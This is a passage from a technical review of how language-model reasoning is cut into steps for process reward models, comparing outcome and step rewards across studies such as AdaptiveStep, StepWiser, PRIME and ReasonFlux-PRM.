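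It is surprising that this works, because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within each total and go unnoticed. The proof relies on different trajectories passing through the same states. If many trajectories lead to a state and the fitted rewards are badly wrong on some of them, later errors can't cancel all of the earlier ones, so the errors show up in the totals. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from the algorithms in use rather than an inherent shortage of information in outcomes.

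In text, however, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, because a language model's state is everything written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a method that trains on preferences, that coverage of states then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories, which can be exponentially worse. If the reference policy makes the right choice half the time at each of 20 steps and the new policy always makes it, $C$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Learning from step rewards depends on the same coefficient, so the formal comparison still holds, but a bound this loose is a poor guide to any real training run.

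The assumption that rewards add up also matters a great deal. Under that assumption, Ren and Xie (2026) showed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner that sees only each trajectory's total reward needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. This is one factor of $H$ more than the known minimum for a learner that sees every step's reward. They then changed the objective so that a trajectory succeeds only if every step does. In the worst case, the learner then needs on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, because almost every trajectory fails and a failure doesn't reveal which step caused it. A mathematical proof is closer to this second case, since one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid.

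Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that gather their own data as they learn, which is closer to how DeepSeek trained R1. They also found that outcomes often suffice. But they constructed a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards as the number of features that determine the reward grows. So in theory, outcomes are nearly as good as step rewards when rewards add up across steps and the data cover the right states, but they can be far worse otherwise.

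### Scores for every token

There is a practical way to get scores inside a response without choosing boundaries. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a language model $\pi_\theta$ as an outcome reward model, but define its score for a response $y$ by comparison with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

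The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. Both models generate one token at a time, so the score for the whole response is a sum of token scores. Training needs only a label for the final answer, and it gives each token an implicit reward. The score of any stretch of text is the sum over its tokens, so the total telescopes as changes in value do.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to any point is a kind of average of $r$ over the reference model's possible continuations. The total therefore behaves like a value, but the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the token scores are consistent with the model's own score for the whole response, but not that this score is any good. In experiments, the method beat a reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* at best-of-N selection with a small fraction of the compute, and adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step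 labels to the training brought no further gain. To rank solutions, though, Yuan and colleagues split them into steps and took the lowest step score, so their final rankings still depended on how the solutions were cut.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. They agree with DeepSeek that process rewards are hard to define, and add that a wrong step can help by ruling out a dead end. Their system, PRIME, doesn't need steps because it scores every token, and it combines those scores with an exact check of the answer. It also retrains the reward model throughout, using the answer checks already produced in training, which eases DeepSeek's concern about the resources needed for retraining. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240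 updates, compared with 36.9% after the same number of updates using answer checks alone.

This is direct evidence against the strong reading of DeepSeek's first premise. But the experiment was far smaller than R1's, and PRIME still relied on problems with checkable answers.

### Noisy values and unsound steps

The derivations above assume exact values, but developers only have estimates. With eight rollouts from a point where the true chance of success is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25, as large as the first step's entire reward in the example. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 200 rollouts per boundary. When the step rewards are added up, errors at the inner boundaries cancel along with the values, but they remain in each step's own reward. Cutting more finely makes this worse, because the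 real change across each step shrinks while the noise in each difference doesn't.

The minimum can also make a solution look weak just because someone cut it into more steps. Suppose the true value is 0.8 throughout a solution and a developer estimates it from eight rollouts at each boundary. The chance that at least one estimate is 0.5 or lower is about 25% with five boundaries and 69% with twenty.

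Training a model to predict values avoids the rollouts, but Guo and colleagues note that every question is like a separate environment, with perhaps eight sampled responses to learn from, and that learned values for language models have proved unreliable. They also found that short segments of fixed length often show no change in value. For short solutions, they therefore place boundaries by counting tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, since the value is more likely to shift there. Any cut is legitimate for a value-based reward, but some are more informative than others, and experiments have measured how much this matters.

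More data won't settle whether a high-value step is correct. The false cancellation in the tank solution leaves the value almost unchanged, wherever the boundaries fall. Developers who reward changes in value no longer have to define a step, but they also stop checking whether the reasoning is correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites work suggesting that correctness and value may be largely independent. In that work, a reward model with a separate output for each did better than one that predicted value alone.

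*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states when a solution's outcome can stand in for the correctness of its steps. It analyses a judge that writes out its thoughts about a solution and is rewarded only for predicting whether the solution succeeds. If the predictions are accurate and success depends closely on every step being right, the thoughts must contain information about which steps are right. The guarantee weakens as success depends less closely on every step being right, and this dependence was loose on ProcessBench's olympiad problems.

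## Experiments that compare ways of cutting reasoning into steps

A common reply to DeepSeek's first premise is that nobody may need to define a step by hand if a model can find workable boundaries. Researchers have tried this either by placing boundaries wherever the policy's next-token prediction is uncertain, or by describing a good step to a language model and having it mark the text. These methods are useful only if the resulting steps produce better rewards than steps split at line breaks. Few experiments come close to testing this by changing only the segmentation.

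Line breaks remain the usual way to divide reasoning into steps. *PDCR* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, describes starting a new step at each line break or sentence end as the most common heuristic. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) call defining a reasoning step "a non-trivial problem" and adopt the delimiter they found most often in earlier work.

### Cutting where the policy hesitates

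Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, argue that fixed symbols rarely mark the points where a solution could go right or wrong. They look for those points in the policy's own probabilities:

1. The policy writes 30 solutions to each training problem, and the team discards duplicates.
2. For every token, they record the probability that the policy gave to the token it chose.
3. They set a threshold so that about 2% of all tokens fall below it, and end a step at each of these low-confidence tokens.
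4. They give each step a hard label from eight rollouts and train a reward model on the labels, much as *Math-Shepherd* did.

The new part is where the steps end. A threshold of 2% gives steps of about 50 tokens on average. Liu and colleagues took the 2% from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which they cite for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking.

If the policy has low confidence in the first digit after "16/64 =" in the tank solution, step 2 ends with "16/64 = 1". That fragment can be given a value label but not a sensible correctness label. AdaptiveStep is therefore a way of placing value labels, and its results have little bearing on rewards for correct steps.

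Line breaks made up only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens in the mathematics data. Tokens in formulas made up 21%, although they were under 4% of all tokens. Conjunctions made up another 29%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy's confidence drops within calculations and at connecting words, points that splitting at line breaks would miss.

The figure for line breaks is weaker evidence than it looks. Line breaks were only 3.85% of all tokens, so they were low-confidence at about 70% of the average rate. When a policy based on Llama wrote the solutions instead, line breaks were 2.5% of all tokens and 6.7% of the low-confidence ones, well above the average rate. The count also leaves out the word that opens the next line. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, argue that the first token of a step tends to be the most uncertain. If so, many line breaks come right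 before an uncertain choice.

A similar problem affects the results for program code. Liu and colleagues report that 80% of the low-confidence tokens were in comments, and that comments made up 19% of all tokens. But their table shows that comments made up about 20% of lines and 74% of tokens. Comments therefore contained only slightly more low-confidence tokens than their length would predict.

The main test of AdaptiveStep compared it with the reward models from *Math-Shepherd* and *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* on best-of-N selection in mathematics. Two policies each answered problems from GSM8K and MATH, giving four sets of candidate solutions. The AdaptiveStep model built on Llama performed best on three of the four. Its training data cost less than 70% as much to build as the data for either of the other two models.

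None of these baselines differs from AdaptiveStep only in how it divides reasoning into steps. Liu and colleagues used released versions of the other models, which were trained on different data and rollouts. *Math-Shepherd* used several models to write and complete solutions, while AdaptiveStep used one. The entropy-regularized model used 16 rollouts per step instead of eight, and a different training objective. Both models had also been trained on parts of the MATH test set, though not on the 500 problems used for evaluation. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for their own weaker results on those problems. The most closely controlled comparison is in the code experiments, where they trained an outcome reward model on the same data with a label only at the end. The process reward model held up better as the number of candidates grew, which supports using steps but provides no evidence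 about where to divide them.

### Scoring at random points

Liu and colleagues also ran a test that counts against their thesis. They had the already trained reward models score each solution at five random positions instead of the usual boundaries. The table gives accuracy when each model was used to choose the best of 64 solutions.

| Reward model | Boundaries in training | Usual points | Random points |
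|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, on Llama | Low-confidence tokens | 90.45 | 90.22 |
| AdaptiveStep, on Mistral | Low-confidence tokens | 85.82 | 86.96 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, on Mistral | Line breaks | 86.50 | 86.20 |
| Entropy-regularized, on Llama | Line breaks | 88.70 | 87.71 |

Scoring at random tokens instead of low-confidence ones lowered one AdaptiveStep model's result by 0.23 points and raised the other's by 1.14. If low-confidence tokens were the right places to judge a solution, random ones should have done clearly worse. On a test of GSM8K's size (1,319 problems), a score near 88% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so most of these gaps are too small to interpret. In the Mistral rows, a model trained at line breaks also scored slightly higher than the one trained at low-confidence tokens when each used its own boundaries.

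Liu and colleagues see the result as a strength because they think training at varied points produced a reward model that can judge a solution at any point. This is possible, because the test changed only where solutions were scored, not where the training labels were placed. But it is equally possible that any reasonable spread of training points would have worked as well. Training a second model on random boundaries, with the same solutions and number of rollouts, would distinguish between the two explanations, but they report no such run.

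The AdaptiveStep paper has better evidence from a test in which the reward model helps write the solution. Whenever the policy's confidence in its most likely next token falls below the threshold, the reward model scores the leading candidates and picks one. With the Mistral-based policy on GSM8K, the better AdaptiveStep model raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5%, while the two competing reward models lowered it to 75.7% and 75.1%. On MATH, all three helped, and AdaptiveStep led by about one point. A model trained only at line breaks has not been trained to score partial sentences, so training with boundaries in the middle of sentences is useful for this task. However, the test favours AdaptiveStep because it requires scores at the same kind of point where that model's training labels were.

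### Chunks that the policy marks itself

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead describes what a step should be, with rules for dividing a solution into "chunks". Each chunk should have a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing one calculation, and its lines should follow one another without interruption. A new chunk begins when the reasoning moves to a new phase, for example from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

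They then taught the policy to apply these rules while it writes. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems, and they kept up to four correct ones per problem. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, inserted chunk tags according to the rules, and they discarded any version in which it had altered the text. They then trained the policy to imitate the tagged solutions. Accuracy on MATH barely changed, rising from 44.2% to 44.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and staying at 73.3% for the 7-billion one. The smaller model's solutions now had 6.0 steps on average, compared with 9.6 when split at blank lines.

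Splitting at blank lines can separate an equation from the words that introduce it. In one example, the policy writes "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", leaves a blank line, and gives the equation. The split makes these two separate steps, so the first has nothing to judge and the second lacks its explanation. The self-marked version keeps the introduction, the equation, and the algebra that follows in one step.

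The example also shows a disadvantage of self-marked steps that Xiong and colleagues don't mention. With $z = x + yi$, the policy wrongly simplifies $z - i + 2$ to $(x+2) + yi$, losing the $-i$. That line is a step of its own in the blank-line version, so a low score would show where the error is, whereas a low score in the self-marked version would cover the whole treatment of the second term.

To measure the effect of the chunks, they trained judges on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with both kinds of step and tested them on ProcessBench. They used two kinds of value label, each based on 16 rollouts. An absolute label is positive if any rollout succeeds, while a relative label is positive if the success rate after the step is more than 0.8 times the rate before it.

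| Label | Training | Blank lines | Self-marked chunks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Supervised | 27.5 | 27.2 | −0.3 |
| Relative | Supervised | 23.9 | 24.1 | +0.2 |
| Absolute | Reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 | +3.7 |
| Relative | Reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 | +5.2 |

Under supervised training, scores on individual problem sets changed more than the averages did. With absolute labels, the score rose by 5.6 points on GSM8K and fell by 5.0 on MATH, so changes of this size on one set may be noise. The gains under reinforcement learning are more convincing because the score rose on all four sets with both kinds of label. These gains were largest on the two olympiad sets, at 4.8 to 9.0 points.

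Xiong and colleagues suggest that chunking removes uninformative steps and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise. But the judges in the lower two rows also write out their reasoning before each verdict, which the supervised judges don't do. This may make them benefit more from steps that make sense on their own. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Segmentation wasn't quite the only difference, either. The chunked solutions came from a policy with extra training on correct answers, and they provided fewer training steps (3.46 million compared with 5.46 million). ProcessBench may also favour the chunks, because a language model divided its solutions at sensible places. But if that were the main cause of the improvement, the supervised judges should have improved too. This is still the closest to a controlled comparison of ways to divide training solutions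 into steps for a process reward model, and well-formed steps did better under one of the two training methods.

### What each boundary costs

Fewer steps also mean less labelling, and this advantage doesn't depend on how the judge is trained. Suppose a solution has $L$ tokens in $K$ equal steps, and a developer samples $M$ rollouts from the end of each. If a rollout is about as long as the rest of the original solution, the policy has to write

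$$M L \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right) = \frac{M L\,(K-1)}{2}$$

tokens to label that one solution. Halving the size of the steps therefore roughly doubles the cost.

In Xiong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter setup, solutions split at blank lines averaged 733 tokens and 9.9 steps. With 16 rollouts per step, the formula gives about 52,000 tokens of labelling per solution. Self-marked solutions averaged 768 tokens and 6.8 steps, which gives about 36,000. Labelling them took about 14 days on eight A100 chips, and by the same estimate the blank-line version would have taken about 20. On the smaller model, the reduction from 5.46 to 3.46 million steps saved about 32 million rollouts.

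AdaptiveStep saves work in the same way. Solutions in its code data had 14.4 lines on average, but only 5.69 steps.

The computation needed for labeling rises much faster with models that reason at length. Xiong and colleagues observed that splitting at blank lines divided the traces of most open reasoning models into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. Labeling such a trace would take about 5.4 million tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as labeling one of the short solutions. Cutting the same trace every 350 tokens would reduce this to about 430,000. Xiong and colleagues left reasoning models out of their experiments for lack of resources. The definition of a step thus affects the amount of computation that DeepSeek weighed against the benefits of process rewards, even if the labels are equally good at every boundary.

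Values can also be estimated without rollouts. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how probable the correct answer becomes after each step. This takes one reading of the text by the model instead of 16 new completions, so adding boundaries requires far less compute. The method still requires a known answer.

### Rules that win one test and lose another

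By 2026, several teams were comparing segmentation rules directly. Li and colleagues, who train reasoning models to write shorter solutions, end each step at the first line break after about 350 tokens and allow at most 25 steps per trace. A step earns a reward if it makes the correct answer more probable than any earlier step did. If a correct solution is longer than the typical correct one for that problem, most of the penalty falls on the steps that contributed least.

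If $\ell_k$ is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens after step $k$, these positive rewards add up to the highest $\ell_k$ minus the starting value $\ell_0$. Adding a boundary can therefore raise the total only if $\ell$ at that boundary exceeds the previous highest value. The way the length penalty is divided among steps is more sensitive to added boundaries, because it depends on how much each step contributed.

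Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model several times, changing only the rule for cutting its reasoning into steps. Before this training, the model scored 83.4% on 500 MATH problems. Cutting by token budget raised the score to 86.5%, cutting at transition words such as "however" to 85.7%, and cutting at line breaks to 84.4%. Cutting at sentence ends lowered it to 79.3%. A run without step rewards, which used only final answers and a penalty on total length, reached 79.5%, so step rewards gave no benefit when the reasoning was cut at every sentence.

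Li and colleagues attribute this to fragments too small for a reliable estimate of their importance. The sentence-based run also produced the shortest solutions, so some of the lost accuracy may come from compressing them too far. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy under the four rules ranged only from 21.3% to 23.3%, a difference of less than one problem in 30.

Steps cut by token count differed in importance, even though counting tokens seems a crude way to find a step. Li and colleagues deleted single steps from 570 correct solutions and had the model continue without them. Removing a step with a high reward lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for one with a low reward.

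Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, found almost the opposite ranking. Their system measures the policy's confidence at the end of each step, rather than using a process reward model. When confidence drops sharply, it inserts the word "wait" to make the policy reconsider. They tested seven segmentation rules on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 64 attempts at each question in five benchmarks.

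| Rule | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Blank lines | 67.1 |
| Single line breaks | 66.0 |
| High-entropy tokens, at least 200 tokens apart | 63.1 |
| Fixed windows of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 63.0, 62.7, 65.0 and 62.7 |

In Yang and colleagues' test, cuts by token count were among the worst, probably in part because such a cut can fall in the middle of a calculation. Li and colleagues instead let each step run on to the next line break. The rules in Yang and colleagues' test also changed how often the system interrupted the policy, so the ranking may partly reflect the number of interruptions and can't be applied directly to rewards.

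In *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026), however, cutting at high-entropy tokens gave the best overall performance. The paper compared this method with cutting at line breaks, using steps that the prompt told the model to number, and using segments that contained a fixed number of low-probability tokens. Adding too many boundaries made the entropy method less effective, because the extra ones fell at tokens where the policy had little uncertainty.

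Each of these three teams found that the rule in its own system worked best. The tests may still have been fair, since developers naturally adjust the rest of a system to suit the rule they are using. But the conflicting results make it unlikely that any of the teams has found the right way to cut reasoning into steps in general.

Researchers also disagree about what a model's uncertainty indicates. *RREDCoT* (2026) points out that a policy may give two synonyms similar probabilities, which produces high entropy even though both words lead to the same continuation. It proposes first splitting at markers such as line breaks, then merging the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains. Luo and colleagues similarly keep only the uncertain tokens that begin a new phase of the argument, such as "thus" or "first", and align the boundaries with whole sentences.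 Their training method beat GRPO by an average of 6.6 points across four mathematics benchmarks, but it also changed the rewards and the order of training, and they didn't test the segmentation separately.

A boundary based on the policy's uncertainty can also move as training changes the policy. *PRPO* (2026) cuts at entropy peaks and scores each segment with a process reward model. It considers whether falling entropy might make the cuts unreliable, and reports that the peaks stood out more as training went on. This finding addresses whether the boundaries remain detectable, but a policy that had grown confident in the false cancellation would no longer trigger a boundary there.

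*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) gives a more general reason for using whole steps. The same move in an argument can begin with "But" or ", but", which a model represents with different tokens. Such details change the credit for individual tokens but not the total for the whole move, because the intermediate terms cancel when the credits are added. Estimates for larger units are also less noisy. This is a reason to use units big enough to contain a complete move, but it doesn't require their boundaries to be exact.

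### How much segmentation matters

The choice between reasonable rules for dividing reasoning into steps usually changed results by zero to five points. Under reinforcement learning, using chunks that the model marked itself raised StepWiser's ProcessBench scores by 3.7 and 5.2 points. With the chunks held fixed, replacing the supervised judge with one that reasons and is trained by reinforcement learning added 8.9 and 12.1 points. On MATH problems, Li and colleagues found a 2.1-point gap between splitting at line breaks and splitting by token budget. Very small steps lowered results more, and in those cases the choice of rule determined whether step rewards helped at all.

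These results fit the weak reading of DeepSeek's first premise much better than the strong one. Several imperfect definitions produced useful rewards, and developers could improve on a poor one by trying others, though that takes work and a rule that suits one system may need replacing in the next. Even splitting at blank lines doesn't give steps of a consistent length across models. The steps averaged about 30 tokens in the reasoning models that Xiong and colleagues looked at, but about 230 in the one that Yang and colleagues used.

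Most of the evidence comes from conditions favorable to segmentation. AdaptiveStep, StepWiser, and Li and colleagues all reward steps according to the chance of reaching a known answer, and a badly placed boundary affects such rewards less than it affects correctness labels. The models in these comparisons had at most about 8 billion parameters, and most of the problems were mathematical.

Yang and colleagues found a larger gap between rules on one benchmark, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaged over their four mathematics competitions, the best and worst of the seven rules were 2.3 points apart. On GPQA they were 6.4 points apart, with 62.7% for splitting at blank lines and 56.3% for 512-token windows. One model and one method can't establish a pattern, but the results suggest that tests on mathematics may understate how much segmentation matters in other subjects.

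## Long reasoning traces, subjects other than mathematics, and agents

Long traces, subjects without exact answers, and agents that act through tools are a harder test of DeepSeek's premise about general reasoning than short mathematical solutions are.

### How many steps a long trace has

Xiong and colleagues expected their self-marked chunks to help most with the traces of reasoning models, which usually contain more than 150 steps when split at blank lines, but they left testing this to others.

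Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tried something similar. They took about 2,000 published traces, replaced every line break with a space, and had a language model divide the text again into distinct units of reasoning. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its own traces in that form. On the 2024 AIME, its traces averaged 12,908 tokens and 25.8 steps, or about 500 tokens per step. A trace of that length would have about 430 steps if it were cut into 30-token pieces.

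Longer steps create a new problem for correctness labels, because a 500-token step has room for both a mistake and its repair.

### What counts as a wrong step

Suppose a reasoning model works on the earlier tank problem, with 16 litres of water in a 64-litre tank, and writes:

1. The tank holds 64 litres and has 16 in it, so 46 litres are empty.
2. 46/64 is about 72%, so the tank is 72% empty.
3. Wait, 16 + 46 is only 62. The empty part must be 48 litres.
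4. Could I compare water levels instead? That would take the tank's shape, which I don't know.
5. 48/64 = 3/4, so the tank is 75% empty.

A model might make a mistake in step 1 of a reasoning trace, build on it in step 2, and correct it in step 3. In step 4, it might try an approach and drop it without writing anything false. The label each step gets depends on the labeling rule.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
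|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the first error onwards is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A step is wrong if it errs or builds on an unrepaired error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A step is good if some rollout from it succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row follows the convention that Uesato and colleagues used for short solutions. It does little harm in short solutions, since a model that can't revise its work seldom recovers from an error. But in this trace, it penalizes the correction as heavily as the error. The bottom row assumes that the model writing the rollouts checks its work, as reasoning models often do. Such a model would probably catch the error from any point in the trace, so the label no longer reveals it.

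Step 4 is sound but contributes nothing, and none of the rows captures this. Penalizing it might teach the policy to waste fewer words or might discourage it from exploring. On a harder problem, the abandoned approach could have been the one that worked.

Backtracking also makes step boundaries matter in a way they don't in a short solution. Suppose a segmenter merges steps 1 to 3 into a single step that finds the empty volume. If any error makes a step wrong, the merged step gets a 0 and the correction gets no credit. If only the step's conclusion counts, it gets a 1 and the label doesn't record the mistake. Without backtracking, the two rules would usually agree, because an uncorrected mistake tends to carry through to the end of the step.

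### Relabelling steps after an error

Yang and colleagues adopted the middle row as their labelling rule. They count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, which they call "error propagation", and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach, which they call "error cessation". They gave these rules to a language-model judge, collected 1.7 million labels, and trained a process reward model on them.

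Applying the rules takes mathematical skill. In one example trace, a chord AB cuts off an arc of 120 degrees and a point C lies on that arc. The model writes that the angle ACB is 60 degrees, then "Wait, no", and then returns to 60 degrees after more reasoning. The doubt was justified, because the angle is actually 120 degrees. A judge that treated "wait" as a sign that the model had corrected an error would label this passage wrongly. When human annotators checked the verdicts and explanations of three judges, they accepted 96.3% of those from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but only 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% from GPT-4o.

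Existing process reward models had trouble scoring solutions that contained self-corrections. Yang and colleagues collected solutions with correct final answers, some without errors and some with errors that the model writing them had later corrected. Math-Shepherd's released model accepted 79% of the error-free solutions but only 27% of the corrected ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the models from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the figures were 98% and 88%. But a scorer that flags a corrected solution may be doing what it was trained to do, because the solution does contain a wrong step. The mistake is to treat the whole solution as wrong because of that step.

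When choosing among 64 candidate answers to each of the 500 MATH problems, their own model reached 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the next best reward model. It also classified individual steps best, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.77, although the test labels came partly from o1 and followed the same definition of a wrong step as the model's training data.

The new labels explain only part of the gain. When Yang and colleagues trained on the same solutions but dropped every label after the first error, accuracy on MATH fell only from 79.2% to 78.0%. When they added more solutions to make up for the lost labels, it returned to 79.2%. On the 2024 AIME, the relabelled version solved seven of the 30 problems, compared with five without the later labels. Labelling steps after the first error therefore seems mainly to provide more training data per solution, though it may also help on hard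 problems.

Labels from rollouts produced a worse reward model than labels from the judge. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU-hours to label nearly a million steps with eight rollouts each. The reward model trained on those labels reached 76.0% on MATH, compared with 78.6% for one trained on the judge's labels for the same solutions. When two different models wrote the rollouts, the resulting hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions grew longer.

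Yang and colleagues also ran a small test that bears directly on DeepSeek's first premise. A distilled version of R1 (a smaller model trained to imitate it) wrote 32 solutions to each 2024 AIME problem. They kept ten per problem, at most two of them correct, and had four reward models each pick one. They split the traces into steps either at blank lines or at words that signal reflection.

| Reward model | Reflection words | Blank lines |
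|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the First Error* | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.7% | 30.0% |

Changing how the traces were cut into steps never changed the result by more than one problem in 30, while replacing the best older reward model with the new one raised it by five. The test is tiny, but it used real long traces and crude cutting rules. In it, what the reward model had learned mattered much more than where the steps ended.

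### Scoring the trace by its final answer

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, use the fact that a reasoning model produces a wandering trace and then a response that is usually a tidy sequence of steps. They found that existing process reward models were much better at judging the responses than the traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's scores for traces from R1 and from a Google model overlapped heavily, but its scores for the responses alone separated the two models more clearly.

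This affected training too. Zou and colleagues used several reward models to select 1,000 examples each from 59,000 traces, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection. The model trained on the examples selected by Math-Shepherd's reward model scored 67.8% on MATH, slightly below the 68.4% from random selection. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's selection gave 77.0%, and a human-curated set gave 78.8%.

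Their own reward model scores each step of a trace in three ways: how similar it is to the matching step of the final response, how sound GPT-4o judges it to be, and how well it follows from the step before. It also scores the whole strategy. GPT-4o summarizes the solution as a template, another model tries to solve the problem from that template, and the score is the fraction of attempts that succeed. A model trained on examples chosen with the combined score reached 84.8% on MATH.

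To compute the similarity score, Zou and colleagues match step $t$ of the trace with step $t$ of the response, which relies on the doubtful assumption that both have the same number of steps. The tank trace has five steps, but its final response might need only two, one to find the 48 empty litres and one to convert them to a percentage. The abandoned idea about water levels would have no counterpart, and every later step would be matched with the wrong one. Zou and colleagues include GPT-4o's verdict partly to protect useful steps that don't resemble the response.

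The reward model nevertheless helped in reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, with either rule-based rewards alone or rule-based rewards mixed with a process reward. The figures are averages over 16 runs.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 50.2% | 38.3% | 89.6% | 47.1% |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 51.2% | 40.8% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
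| With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 54.6% | 44.2% | 94.8% | 51.6% |

DeepSeek's report lacks this kind of comparison. The process reward performed better here, with what Zou and colleagues describe as a moderate increase in training time. But the algorithm averaged the step scores, added the strategy score, and gave every token in the response the same credit, so it never used the scores to tell good steps from bad ones. The gain came from a more detailed judgment of the whole response, which is less sensitive to exact step boundaries than credit for each step would be.

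### Reasoning models as judges of steps

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, asked whether training on outcomes already teaches a model to judge steps. They prompted R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. Neither model's reinforcement learning for reasoning had used process rewards. R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B scored 83.7, while the best dedicated reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3.

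When Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on final answers alone, its score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model judges steps, rose along with its accuracy in solving problems. On GSM8K and MATH, most of the improvement in judging came within the first 80 updates, earlier than the improvement in solving.

They then had Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rerank answers from R1 and QwQ-32B on three mathematics competitions, with 8 to 64 answers per problem, and compared it with a majority vote. The reward model did better in two of the 24 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in 17. Each difference was about one problem. With 64 samples per problem, QwQ-32B produced at least one correct answer to 93.3% of the 2025 AIME problems, but each method chose a correct answer for only 76.7%.

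Segmentation can't explain the ProcessBench result, because every judge received the same steps, but it might explain the reranking result. Feng and colleagues ranked each answer by its lowest step score, but they don't specify whether the reward model read the traces or only the final responses, or how they divided the text. If it read traces split at blank lines, the lowest score would be a poor measure of the whole answer, because it penalizes solutions with many steps. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, a solution with ten sound steps would have no false alarms 90% of the time, but a trace with 150 would have none only 22% of the time. A mistake that the trace later corrected would also lower a good answer's rank, even if the model scored that step accurately.

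The judge's ability is at least as likely an explanation. When R1 and QwQ-32B judged their own answers, they often beat the majority vote, by up to 6.7 points on the 2025 AIME. Their judgment was still poor on the hardest problems. In one case, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, and only two of those were correct.

### Criteria for other subjects

Of the other subjects, code is the closest to mathematics. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, and used both to choose among programs written by three models on four coding benchmarks. The mathematics version did better in eight of the twelve comparisons and the code version in two, with two ties. What a reward model learns about good steps in mathematics evidently carries over to code. The benefit was smallest for the only reasoning model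 of the three, an early version of QwQ-32B. Compared with a majority vote, the mathematics version improved its results by an average of 1.1 points, against 4.7 for a conventional 7-billion-parameter coding model.

Code is a mild test of general reasoning, though, because programs also have exact requirements and a computer can run them. The science questions in GPQA are a mild test too, because they have known answers. Process rewards from ReasonFlux-PRM raised accuracy on GPQA by 4.5 points for the distilled R1 and by 2.2 points for a conventional model. Rewards from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which specializes in mathematics, raised the distilled R1's accuracy by 2.0 points but lowered the conventional model's by 0.3 points.

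In subjects without exact answers, it becomes harder to say what a good step is. A step in a legal memo that states a rule needs to be accurate, while one that weighs two precedents needs to be fair to both. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*, argue that a fixed standard can't cover such variety. Their system, DG-PRM, builds up a stock of standards and picks from it for each step:

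1. A language-model judge compares better and worse answers and writes down the criteria that separate them.
2. A clustering algorithm arranges the criteria in a tree, with broad headings above specific criteria.
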